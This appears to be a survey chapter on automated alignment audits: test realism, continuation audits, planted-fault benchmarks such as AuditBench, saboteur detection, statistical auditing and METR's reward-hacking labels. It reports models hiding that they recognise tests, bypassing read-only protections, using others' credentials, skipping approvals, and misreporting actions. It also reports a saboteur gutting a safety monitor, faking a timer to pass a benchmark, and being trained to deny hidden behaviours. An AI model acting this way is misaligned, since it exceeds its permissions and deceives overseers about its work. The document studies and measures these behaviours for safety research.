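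All of these rates are far below 50%. Even after critique refinement, Opus 4.8 judged the audit less realistic in 93 of 100 pairings. Yet models can stop mentioning the test almost entirely. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 4.7's score for voiced suspicion fell from 0.31 with Dish alone to 0.01 with critique refinement added. A lack of voiced suspicion is therefore poor evidence that a model can't recognise the test.

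Outlandish scenarios don't explain all of the remaining gap. Ahlqvist and colleagues also took the opening requests from 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the auditor simulate each session from there. On Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, neither technique alone reached a 20% win rate, so the simulation was still recognizable as one even during routine programming.

Critique refinement costs somewhat more than the 235-turn audits described earlier, and it gives the target model influence over its own test. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign that a model used this influence to warn its other copy, but they didn't investigate this.

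Even if a model couldn't tell a sandbox from real use, evaluators would still need evidence that the test results transfer. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a framework for assessing test environments, treats this evidence as a separate requirement. Evaluators get it by comparing outcomes in the sandbox, such as success rates or safety incidents, with outcomes in real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared how realistic the transcripts looked, which doesn't show whether models misbehave as often in the sandbox as in real use.

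### Realism changes which faults appear

When critique refinement was used to make the audit more convincing, scores for concerning conduct rose on Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but fell on GPT-5.5. One might expect scores to rise on all four, because models would no longer be on their best behaviour.

The audits changed in much the same way for all four models, becoming longer, more gradual and less blatant, so Ahlqvist and colleagues attributed the difference to how each model responded. In ordinary audits, GPT-5.5's bad scores came largely from drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had documents proving wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody to appeal to. The realistic audits never combined these conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns internally instead.

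Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary audits, but in the realistic ones it often went along with harmful tasks embedded in routine work, even after identifying the problem in its reasoning. In the realistic audits, Opus 4.8 skipped approval steps and reported actions it hadn't taken. The ordinary audits were shorter and left less opportunity for this. A developer who looked only at the overall scores would miss that the two kinds of audit found different faults.

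A more realistic audit can also fail to test the intended behavior. After Anthropic's changes to Petri, several models took fewer unrequested actions. Anthropic's staff read the transcripts and concluded that this was likely because some models missed the temptations, which now came later in the conversation, among mundane material.

Critique refinement had a similar problem when GPT-5.5 wrote the critiques. A score for how closely the audit followed its seed fell from 0.88 to 0.73, mostly because GPT-5.5's advice on realism ignored the purpose of the test. Only about 9% of its critiques took the seed's goal into account, compared with 49% of Opus 4.8's.

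When a misconduct score falls after testers make the environment more realistic, the model may be behaving well in a setting it believes is real, or it may never have encountered the temptation to misbehave. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite Gram, a similar auditing system for agents built on Google's Gemini models. Its developers found that measured sabotage fell nearly to zero when they made the environment more realistic and nudged the agents less. Without the transcripts, either explanation could fit this result.

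### Starting from a real session

An auditor model has much less to invent when it only has to continue a real session. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Sean Lim and Clement Neo of Neo Research used public records of 100 sessions in which people worked with a coding agent, drawn from 41 software projects. A model chose where to cut each session to suit the scenario, and an auditor model then continued it by playing the user and the tools for up to three exchanges. Judge models read the full transcript but scored only what happened after the cut. Running each session with three scenarios and three target models produced 900 audits.

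Lim and Neo had a judge model compare 90 of the audits with other real sessions, and it picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the real sessions from which those audits started 43% of the time, so the continuations were almost as realistic by this measure. It picked audits that the auditor built from scratch 29% of the time. Across the 900 audits, a scanner found five transcripts in which the target model might have suspected a test and none in which it clearly did. The scanner also flagged one of the 100 original sessions for possible suspicion.

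This 42% isn't comparable with the 26% that critique refinement reached on Sonnet 4.6. Lim and Neo's judge was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that picked even the from-scratch audits 29% of the time, while Ahlqvist and colleagues used each target as its own judge. The 42% also comes from continuations of only ten sessions. The comparison within Lim and Neo's study is sounder, since the same judge model scored all three groups against the same real sessions.

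The choice of scenario affected the results more than the choice of target. When the targets' own login failed and a colleague's login was in a nearby file, they used the colleague's in 1 to 6 of 100 audits, depending on the model. When the user only asked questions, the targets made changes anyway in 6 to 31 of 100 audits. When a file they needed to edit was read-only, they bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100.

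In that last test, removing the protection might have been a reasonable repair, because a file can be read-only by mistake. Lim and Neo reran the test with a project rule that forbade editing read-only files or changing their permissions. With the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never bypassed the protection, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits. The original test had not shown this difference, because without the rule all three models failed at similar rates of roughly 90%.

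Lim and Neo had a person judge 30 of the same cases without first seeing the judges' verdicts. The person agreed in all 18 cases they could decide from the login and locked-file scenarios, but in only seven of ten from the questions scenario. All three disagreements were about whether edits to comments or documentation counted as changes.

The method has weaknesses of its own. Sometimes the target never had the chance to misbehave, for instance because it never ran a command that would have revealed the colleague's login. All the original sessions came from Claude Code, and none of the targets was a Claude model, so a target might have noticed that it hadn't written the earlier replies. The method also needs records of real use. Public records exist for programming, but an outside auditor of a bank's or hospital's agent would probably need the operator's cooperation to get them.

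### A stronger auditor in a partly real environment

Evaluators could also let agents act on real systems, but agents taking hacking tests have already attacked real websites. Kefan Song and Yanjun Qi's *ANCHOR*, the system that gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a far higher harm score than Petri did, is only partly simulated. It tests production agents that produce real files, but for safety, a language model imitates the email, spreadsheets, databases and cloud services, following ToolEmu's approach. Song and Qi's description of the agents as taking real actions in a live environment, in contrast to Petri's simulated tools, is therefore only partly accurate.

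Haiku refused 78.6% of harmful requests under Petri and none under Song and Qi's auditor. Giving Petri Song and Qi's tasks and a stronger auditor model did not close the gap. Song and Qi attribute the remaining gap to their specially trained auditor and the software that directs it, so the difference in scores is weak evidence about the effect of the environment.

Their other experiments support that explanation. Letting their auditor build a realistic workplace around Haiku raised the harm and risk score only from 82.1 to 85.9. Running another target model, Qwen3-235B, in a different agent program also raised its rating for the scale of possible harm, from 57.7 to 70.7, though the model refused nothing in either program. A cleaner comparison would put both auditors in the same environment with the same tasks.

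### Changing only what the auditor reads

Slater and colleagues made a smaller change and got some of the largest differences. They tested four auditor-target pairs, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as auditors and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as targets. All the tests involved coding agents and covered harmful compliance (building something harmful because it looks like part of ordinary work), reward hacking, and sycophancy, which here meant approving a faulty code change under pressure from the user.

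In the plain condition, the auditor model had only its instructions. In another condition it could also browse the codebase of a real open-source tool that checks database scripts. In a third, it could read transcripts of the target model taking a published benchmark for a similar behaviour, along with the abstract of the benchmark's paper. Slater and colleagues planned 20 runs of up to 60 turns for each combination and averaged the scores of three judge models. For reward hacking, the averages on the ten-point scale were:

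| Auditor and target | Plain | With codebase | With benchmark transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Grok 4.5 as a target ranged from 1.3, close to the lowest possible score, to 9.1.

The transcripts were meant to show the auditor the particular target's habits. Slater and colleagues reran the test with the benchmark's abstract and no transcripts, and most of the rise remained. The abstract describes agents deleting tests they can't pass, and tasks that no honest agent can complete. The auditor had apparently learned how to set up a situation that invites cheating, and knowing the target's record added little.

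The codebase lowered scores only in the two pairs with Grok as auditor. The other two pairs were already near the bottom of the scale, so they had little room to fall. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have tied the auditor to a less provocative scenario, or that targets cheat less when the work looks real. The judges' realism ratings rose in the two pairs where cheating fell, from 6.8 to 8.3 and from 6.3 to 7.5, which fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first.

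Slater and colleagues then repeated the experiment with Kissane and colleagues' reward-hacking seeds and library of codebases. The codebases lowered the scores in three of the four pairs, but the transcripts no longer raised them. Under Kissane and colleagues' yes-or-no scoring, neither effect was statistically significant. That coarser scoring may partly explain why Kissane and colleagues had found no significant change in cheating.

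The extra reading had no consistent effect on harmful compliance or sycophancy. In the harmful compliance tests, the provider's safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 from auditing as a possible cybersecurity risk, except when it had the codebase. Slater and colleagues had to leave the affected pairs out of the analysis.

### How far the judges agreed

Slater and colleagues measured agreement among their judges with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement chance would produce:

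*α* = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The version used in the paper treats scores of 2 and 9 as a worse disagreement than scores of 2 and 3. Alpha was 0.63 for harmful compliance, 0.69 for reward hacking and 0.75 for sycophancy, which the paper calls moderate agreement. The judges still disagreed 25% to 37% as much as they would have by chance.

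GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 ranked the transcripts similarly, with correlations of about 0.9, while MiniMax M2.5's correlations with them were lower, at 0.60 to 0.73. Averaging the three scores reduces MiniMax's influence when the other two agree, which helps only if MiniMax is the one making the mistakes. Slater and colleagues collected no human labels, so whether it is remains unknown. They had planned to use Claude Sonnet 5 as the only judge but switched to the panel because Sonnet refused too often.

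Disagreement among the judges probably doesn't explain the large shifts in reward hacking, because the same panel scored every condition and a lenient judge would have lowered the scores in every column. It does matter for small differences, such as 1.4 versus 1.7. On realism, agreement among the judges (alpha) was between −0.04 and 0.15. Slater and colleagues point out that most of the realism scores fell in a narrow range, which makes any disagreement look large. Even so, the ratings are of little use for telling a fairly realistic run from a slightly more realistic one.

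### What this means for a pass mark

If a regulator required coding models to have an average reward-hacking score of 3 or lower, DeepSeek V4 Flash would, on Slater and colleagues' figures, pass in three of the six combinations of auditor and reading material and fail in the other three. The overall result would depend on how the regulator combined the six averages, because their mean is 3.4, a fail, and their median is 2.8, a pass.

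Scores also vary randomly between runs. With Grok as auditor in the plain condition, DeepSeek's average of 3.9 has a 95% confidence interval from 2.8 to 4.9, so 20 runs are too few to tell which side of the threshold it falls on. Narrowing the interval to half a point either side of the average would take about 90 runs.

A regulator might instead require a model to do no worse than an accepted reference model in the same test. That would be less arbitrary, but the sycophancy results show that the comparison between two models can also change with the test environment. With GPT-5.6 as auditor and no extra reading, Grok did clearly better than DeepSeek, scoring 3.4 to DeepSeek's 5.7. With the codebase, Grok scored 5.0 and DeepSeek 4.1, a difference small enough to be chance.

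The regulator could fix the configuration, including the auditor and judge models, the seeds, the reading material and the numbers of turns and runs. Developers' results would then be comparable, but they would all miss whatever that auditor misses. If the regulator had chosen GPT-5.6 with no extra reading, both targets would have passed comfortably at 1.7, and nobody would have seen what Grok found. A fixed configuration can also become unusable or outdated. Ahlqvist and colleagues warn that companies may update or withdraw the commercial models their results depend on. A regulator could choose an auditor whose weights it can keep, but that auditor would gradually fall behind the models it tests.

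Publishing the configuration would let outsiders repeat the audit and let developers contest a failing result. It would also let developers prepare for the exact test. Teams of AI agents have raised models' scores on Petri-based audits within a week, and published seeds can end up in the training data of later models.

Varying the configuration would make the test harder to prepare for and reveal fragile results, but it would cost more. Using two auditors and three kinds of reading, with 20 runs of each combination, would take 120 audits for a single behaviour. At the $2.90 estimated earlier for a 30-turn Petri scenario, those audits would cost about $350, and 60-turn runs would probably cost more than twice as much. Having a person spend 20 minutes on each transcript, at $150 an hour, would add $6,000. The regulator would also need a rule for combining the results, and the verdict on DeepSeek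 has already depended on whether the mean or the median was used. If the regulator kept the variations secret, a developer that failed couldn't check whether the test had been fair.

Combining these approaches seems more workable than using any one alone. The regulator could publish one fixed configuration for comparing models, hold back others that change each round, and release those after the round ends. Before failing a model, the regulator would have a person read the transcripts behind the score and confirm that the scenarios were sound. Slater and colleagues recommend trying out several auditor models before starting a study. A regulator that did so would learn how much its pass mark depends on the auditor before any developer had to meet it.

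## AuditBench, which tries automated auditors on models with planted faults

Comparing several auditor models can show that they disagree, but not which one is right. To find that out, researchers need a model whose faults they already know, and the simplest way to get one is to plant the faults themselves. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour and not to admit to it. Then they give the model to an auditor without saying what the behaviour is, and count how often the auditor identifies it.

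People played the first of these *auditing games*. In one that Anthropic organised, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden goal of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers during training. But a team that has learned the answer can't play again with the same model, and skilled auditors are too scarce for a large sample. Researchers can start an AI auditor afresh as often as they like.

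### Anthropic's three auditing agents

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced three agents for different parts of an audit. The first, an investigator, attempted the same challenge as the human teams. It could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools, which read the model's internal activity. It found the hidden goal in 13% of runs, and often failed because it stuck to an early hypothesis.

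Anthropic then ran many investigators in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. That is no better than four independent attempts, which would succeed at least once 43% of the time if each had a 13% chance. Presumably the runs made some of the same mistakes, or the right answer sometimes got lost among the other findings.

The second agent designs, codes and runs a test for a behaviour that a researcher names, such as flattery. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished a model with the planted behaviour from one without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours.

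The third agent holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, looking for any worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, though a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. With only ten behaviours, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The investigator's figures have a different weakness, because Anthropic developed and tested that agent on the same game.

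### How AuditBench plants a fault

A game with one hidden goal can't show whether an auditor is good in general. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, March 2026) provides 56 models with planted faults, all based on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and an investigator to audit them. This investigator is separate from Petri and from Anthropic's earlier investigator.

The models have 14 hidden behaviours between them. Some, such as flattering the user or encouraging emotional attachment, appear in nearly every conversation. Others need a trigger. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and treats everyone else normally. Another argues against AI regulation when specific legislation comes up. A third puts coded messages about AI welfare into its output, but only when it classifies its task as writing training data for other models.

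The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, they instructed a Claude model to display the behaviour, collected 6,000 of its conversations and trained the target model to imitate them, leaving out the instruction. In *synthetic document training*, they trained the target on 40,000 invented documents from a fictional world where researchers had discovered the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4. During the audit, the target's standing instructions identify it as PRISM-4.

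Many of the resulting models confessed when asked. To stop this, the researchers had other models try to extract confessions through direct questions, role play and tricks, then used the conversations to train the targets further. In the milder version of this training, the target imitated the conversations after a filter had rewritten any confessions. In the stronger version, which used a method called KTO, the target also learned from the original confessions, marked as answers to avoid. Before this training, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the transcript-trained models on about 9%. The stronger version reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

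Two ways of planting 14 behaviours and two ways of teaching concealment give the 56 models.

### The tools and the results

The investigator runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questions the target, keeps a log and finishes with up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A separate model then checks whether any of the guesses is right. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 sets of tools and ran each set 16 times on each model, for 11,648 audits in all.

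Every set included ordinary chat. Some of the additions needed no access to the target's internals:

- **Prefilling:** the investigator writes the first words of the target's answer and lets the target finish it.
- **User sampling:** the target writes what it expects a user to say, which can reveal the kind of user it met in training.
- **Text completion:** the target continues a piece of raw text, such as a letter, outside its usual role as an assistant.
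- **Petri transcripts:** the investigator can read the 50 most bizarre or concerning conversations from a Petri run of about 318.

The first three also had a *scaffolded* version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, sends them all to the target and returns the answers together.

The remaining tools were *white-box*, which means they need access to the model's internal activity. A sparse autoencoder breaks that activity into features that people can label, such as "AI governance". An activation oracle is a model trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. The logit lens shows which words are most likely partway through the target's calculation. Steering adds a signal to the activity, for instance to make the target more honest.

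In the first results, the investigator succeeded in about 37% of runs with chat alone and in more than half with scaffolded user sampling or scaffolded text completion. The white-box tools did less well overall, but they exposed some faults that chat missed. The table shows the results for the model that opposes AI regulation, in the version trained on documents and with the milder concealment.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
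|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 15 |
| Scaffolded text completion | 15 |

The overall success rates were measured before the team corrected a mistake in the data for the stronger concealment training. About 11% of the examples had unintentionally taught the target to write as the user, so some targets finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply as well. After a scan of the audit transcripts revealed this fault, the team fixed the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

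On the corrected models, the training method still made a large difference. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder concealment, but in 22.2% on transcript-trained models with the stronger kind. On the harder group, nine of the 12 added tools did worse than chat alone, and the best of the 12 added only 2.1 percentage points. A vendor could therefore truthfully report very different success rates for much the same auditor, depending on which models it was tested on.

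### Why a good tool may not help the investigator

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator by checking whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the fault. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits. The researchers call this difference the *tool-to-agent gap*.

This is partly because the investigator underused its tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never used it. Among document-trained models, it found only about 15% of the faults that scaffolded text completion reliably exposed. The scaffolding helped because the investigator no longer had to think of good prompts and keep sending them.

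Some tools misled the auditor. When it read summaries of the Petri transcripts, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, its questions were about ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, that had nothing to do with the planted fault. On the easiest group of models, the success rate was 5 points lower with Petri than with chat alone, and 11 points lower with honesty steering, which made targets confess to faults they didn't have.

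Petri did poorly as a source of hints, but this was a limited test of Petri itself. Most of its default scenarios offer chances for sabotage, while AuditBench's faults include excessive enthusiasm and defending the dignity of inanimate objects. A researcher who suspected one of those faults would write different seeds to test for it.

Sometimes the investigator had the evidence and misread it. Petri's summaries of one model described its enthusiasm growing as the conversation went on, which was the planted behaviour, but the investigator reported flattery. Another model fakes solutions to impossible programming problems. The sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tried an impossible problem. A person with programming experience might have made the connection, so these failures are partly due to Haiku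 4.5's limits, and a stronger model could get more from the same tools.

### A tool that makes models describe themselves

The best later result came from a new tool, described in *Introspection Adapters* (2026). Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained roughly 600 models with known behaviours, all from the same base model. They then trained one small add-on that makes each of those models describe its own behaviour when asked. They hoped the add-on would also work on models it had not been trained on.

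On AuditBench, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the add-on, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box tool. The figures for the older tools are consistent with AuditBench's first results, so they probably predate the correction too. When Shenoy and colleagues questioned the 56 models directly with the add-on attached, 50 gave a correct description at least some of the time.

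The add-on did less well on a copy of the model from Anthropic's original game, which has 52 planted habits that serve one hidden goal. It got the model to admit 16 of the habits, compared with two without it, but never the goal that would have explained them to an auditor.

It also produces false confessions. Shenoy and colleagues tried it on two models that deliberately underperform in tests, taken from an auditing game by the UK AI Security Institute in which ten earlier methods had failed. These models claimed something like underperforming in 33.0% of answers, while AuditBench models without that fault did so in 15.8%. If an auditor thought there was a 20% chance that a model was underperforming, one such confession should raise that to only about 34%.

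Outside auditors often couldn't use the tool, because attaching the add-on requires access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Training the add-on also requires hundreds of related models.

### What a clean report is worth

Detection rates matter most when an auditor reports no fault. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 models (20%) have a hidden fault, and the auditor never raises a false alarm. An auditor that detects 40% of faults catches 80 and misses 120, so a model with a clean report still has a 120 in 920 chance of being faulty, or about 13%. An auditor that detects 90% misses only 20, which lowers the chance to 20 in 820, or about 2.4%.

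In general, if *p* is the chance of a fault before the audit and *d* is the detection rate, the chance after a clean report is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*).

A second clean report from the 40% auditor would lower the 13% to about 8% if its misses were independent, but they probably aren't. AuditBench's investigator reliably finds flattery using chat alone, but it found the opposition to AI regulation in only one of 16 runs. If an auditor always found the same 40% of faults and never found the rest, repeating the audit would add nothing. Changing the tools would help more than rerunning the audit.

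The assumption of no false alarms is generous. If the 40% auditor also flagged a quarter of the sound models, it would flag 280 of the 1,000, and only 80 of those (29%) would have a fault. A model it didn't flag would still have a 17% chance of a fault, only slightly below the original 20%.

AuditBench can't supply this false-positive rate, because all 56 of its models are faulty. Its scoring is also lenient, because the investigator can submit ten guesses and succeed if only one is right, whereas a developer would have to check all ten. *Distill to Detect* (2026), which reuses the investigator on models with hidden preferences, is stricter in one respect. It counts a session as a success only if the final report names the exact preference, such as owls or Fanta.

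### A blind test that included sound models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include models without planted faults. The researchers trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work and kept two versions without that training. Anthropic's internal version of Petri audited all five, using about 700 seeds. Sam Bowman then had two hours to identify the saboteurs from the results, the same job he does in the company's real audits.

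He got all five models right, which someone tossing a coin for each would do once in 32 tries. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each of the others. The automated reports and average scores on their own exposed only one of the three saboteurs.

The transcripts already contained the evidence against the other two, and the judge model had almost always flagged it. It didn't show in the average scores because all five models misbehaved in minor ways, and a few acts of sabotage hardly changed the totals. Bowman found most of the examples by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Average scores would have been enough if the sound models had behaved as well as the public Sonnet 4.5, so the automated auditor failed partly because the comparison was unusually noisy.

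The saboteurs made no effort to hide. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported that the monitor was fixed. Treutlein and colleagues acknowledge that a subtler saboteur, or one that recognised the audit, might have escaped. Three successes out of three are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as about 30%. The test is still a good reason to have a person read the worst transcripts, even when the average looks fine.

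### Betting against the model

A detection rate describes an auditor's record over many models. In a single audit, the auditor usually picks each test after seeing earlier results and stops when it has seen enough. Ordinary significance tests aren't valid for audits run this way, because someone who checks the result after every case and stops at the first significant one will eventually report a fault in a model that has none.

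*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem by treating the audit as a series of bets. Suppose the shop requires its refund assistant to handle at least 80% of cases correctly for every sizeable group of customers. The auditor starts with $1. Before each test, it chooses a group and bets that the assistant will fail. A failure doubles the auditor's money, and a success reduces it by a quarter.

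If the assistant is right exactly 80% of the time, the bet breaks even on average, because 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 2 = 1. If the assistant does better, the auditor loses money on average. Six failures in ten cases would turn the $1 into $20.25. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 through bets that are fair or worse is at most one in 20, so an auditor that declares a fault at $20 will wrongly flag a sound model at most 5% of the time.

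In the general form, *q* is the required success rate and *q* − *δ* is the lower rate the auditor bets on. After each result *Y*, the auditor multiplies its money by

(probability of *Y* at a success rate of *q* − *δ*) / (probability of *Y* at a success rate of *q*).

With *q* at 0.8 and *δ* at 0.2, a failure gives 0.4/0.2 = 2 and a success gives 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, as in the example. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below *α*, the auditor stops when its money reaches 1/*α*.

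The auditor places each bet before seeing the result, so it can use earlier results to choose its next test. If the assistant mishandles two late refunds, the auditor can bet that it will mishandle more. Those bets will make money if the assistant really is bad at late refunds, but they are no better than fair if the first two failures were bad luck. The auditor can also stop at any time, because a gambler can't make a fair game profitable by choosing when to leave.

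Passing a model takes longer. The auditor sets a budget of *m* tests and, after using it up, starts a second series of bets that the model will succeed on the cases where the auditor considers it weakest. Zhou and colleagues prove that a valid procedure's chance of passing a model before the budget is used up can't exceed its error rate, since the remaining tests might still reveal a fault.

Even then, the pass only means that this auditor's strategy didn't find a fault. Zhou and colleagues prove that if the strategy would eventually find a failing group whenever one exists, then as the budget grows, passing the audit becomes equivalent to having no failing group. The equivalence doesn't hold for a weaker auditor. In their simulations, auditors that followed a fixed plan often passed a model with a deliberate weakness in chemistry. The statistics were correct, since the model had passed those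 audits, but a reader could easily have mistaken the result for proof that the model was sound.

They also tested the method on a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. The system agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An automated auditor that wasn't told the categories learned to concentrate on those with lower agreement. In some experiments, the method reached a conclusion after as few as 20 cases.

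In these experiments, the guarantee covered only failing groups that made up at least 5% of cases. The AuditBench model that gives Anthropic researchers only praise could therefore pass without violating the guarantee, because those researchers would be a far smaller share of its users. The calculation also assumes that the scores are right, so a judge model that mistakes good answers for failures will win bets it should have lost.

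Zhou and colleagues leave measuring the auditor's strength to future work. Planted faults are one way to measure it, but finding 14 known behaviours would be far from enough to meet the condition in their proof.

### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

Real faults usually arise by accident. For example, a model trained on customer-service conversations might become more willing to help with harmful requests. Training a model on one chosen behaviour tends to leave clear traces in its internal activity, so a planted fault may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually from many kinds of training. Planted faults may also differ in kind from accidental ones.

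Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, used accidental faults instead. They collected 213 public models that other people had adapted for their own purposes, gave them 1,523 prompts from safety tests, and measured how much more or less harmful each model's answers were than those of the model it came from. Then they trained add-ons like the introspection adapter to report those changes. The add-ons also worked on models and types of harm they hadn't seen in training, which suggests the approach can also work on faults that weren't planted.

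This answers part of the objection, but the answer key came from existing safety tests scored by a judge model, so it can contain only faults that those tests detect. The main reason for planting faults is that an answer key can't include faults nobody has discovered.

If planted faults are easier to find than accidental ones, AuditBench's results are too optimistic, and an auditor that misses more than three-quarters of the hardest planted faults has done badly on an easy test. A developer can learn more from that result than from a high score. But planted faults may not be easier in every way, since the researchers trained these models to deny them and an accidental fault may come with no such training. One accidental fault, the habit of writing the user's replies, showed up in about a fifth of the transcripts that the team scanned.

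There is some direct evidence that auditors tested on planted faults can find real ones. Anthropic reports that its red-teaming agent found behaviours in the Claude 4 models that nobody had planted, including a tendency towards what the company called "spiritual bliss". Nobody knows how many other unplanted behaviours the agent missed, so we can't calculate a detection rate from these findings.

The gap between AuditBench's easiest and hardest groups is probably the best available guide to how uncertain that detection rate is, since a developer can't know in advance which group its model's fault would resemble. If the prior chance of a fault is 20% and the auditor raises no false alarms, a clean report lowers that chance to about 11% at the detection rate for the easiest group and about 16% at the rate for the hardest.

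## AI judges compared with human reviewers on METR's transcripts

Planted faults test whether an auditor can work out what is wrong with a model. Most automated audits also require the auditor to read the transcript of a single run and decide whether the agent misbehaved. Researchers can check this narrower skill by having people read the same transcripts and comparing the verdicts. Ahlqvist and colleagues did this with 65 transcripts, Lim and Neo with 30, and METR with 2,690.

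### What METR labelled

METR had started using judge models to look for cheating in its tests of new models, but it had no human verdicts to check the judges against. METR's *MALT* (2025), short for Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts, provides those verdicts. The dataset contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 tasks, mostly software and research problems from METR's own test suites. METR published 7,179 of the transcripts in October 2025 and withheld those from tasks that weren't already public.

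The labels mainly concern reward hacking and sandbagging. In one reward-hacking transcript, an agent had to make a training script run faster while still training the model, but it submitted a link to the original, untrained model. *Sandbagging* means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test, for example by planting errors, pretending to be a weaker model, or inventing a respectable excuse for not doing the task.

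| Type of transcript | Number |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking, unprompted | 103 |
| Giving up with ample resources left, unprompted | 32 |
| Reasoning about what kind of task it is, unprompted | 15 |
| Other unprompted behaviour, such as evaluation awareness | 34 |
| Sandbagging and similar behaviour, prompted | 1,505 |
| Harmless, checked by a person | 1,014 |
| Presumed harmless, unchecked | 8,229 |

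Some transcripts have more than one label. METR found the unprompted cases by searching, with some help from models, for suspiciously high scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and then had people review them. Because METR searched where misbehavior seemed likely, the numbers don't measure how often agents misbehave.

METR found no natural examples of severe sandbagging in the same search, so it created some by instructing Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag in various ways without getting caught. The model often mentioned these instructions in its written reasoning, so METR had another Claude model edit those mentions out. For example, "Since I'm supposed to sabotage this task" became "I want to sabotage this task". METR checked about a hundred edited transcripts and found no mistakes.

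The dataset contains only 103 cases of reward hacking, though these are real. It has plenty of sandbagging, but almost all of it comes from one model following instructions to sandbag, often quite openly. A judge that detects this sandbagging may still miss a model that hides an ability for its own reasons.

The 8,229 unchecked transcripts can't serve as a standard either. METR estimates that 6% of their labels are wrong, or about 490 transcripts. If those transcripts contain misconduct, a perfect judge would flag all of them and appear to have a false-positive rate of 6%. METR avoided this problem by testing judges only on transcripts that a person had reviewed.

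### The first judges

METR cut each transcript into chunks, put the first five messages at the start of each chunk for context, and asked the judge model for a score from 0 to 10 with a reason. The evaluator then chooses a cutoff score. A lower cutoff catches more bad transcripts but also flags more harmless ones.

METR estimated that its staff could handle a false-positive rate of around 5% during an evaluation, or 50 false alarms per 1,000 harmless transcripts. At that rate, its best judges caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. GPT-5 did best overall. The Claude judges did fairly poorly, and METR suspected this was because it had given every judge the same instructions without tuning them. If the 87% is based on all 103 cases of reward hacking, the true detection rate could be from about 79% to 92%.

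Hiding the agent's written reasoning from the judges made little difference to how well they detected reward hacking, though few of those transcripts had visible reasoning. An agent that cheats usually leaves evidence in its code. The judges were noticeably worse at detecting sandbagging without the reasoning, because a deliberate failure can look exactly like an honest one. METR also had a model rewrite the reasoning to make it shorter, vaguer, partly in other languages, or full of digressions. The judges did about as well with these versions as with the original reasoning.

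The AI judges missed some obvious cheating. In one case, an agent that had to speed up a piece of code replaced the clock that the scoring program would read with one that recorded a thousandth of the time. It described the trick in a code comment. The judge, o4-mini, gave this a 0 and wrote that the agent had made valid improvements "without manipulating the scoring script, mocking timers, or exploiting the environment".

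The judges also rarely used the middle of the scale, though GPT-5 spread its scores more than the others did. If most scores are 0 or 10, moving the cutoff from 4 to 6 changes very little, so an evaluator who wants fewer false alarms may have no good way to get them.

METR doesn't think good results on MALT are enough to show that a judge can detect real dangers. A model that convincingly imitates a weaker one may leave nothing suspicious in any single transcript. Detecting the imitation would require comparing the model's performance across many tasks, which none of these judges did.

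### The rerun a year later

Andy Hall and Dan Thompson reran METR's test in October 2026, after METR had relied heavily on AI analysts in its investigation of the Hugging Face breach. They used two of the original judges, GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, and three newer ones, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They describe the work as a pilot and published it in their own newsletter, so it should carry less weight than a peer-reviewed paper.

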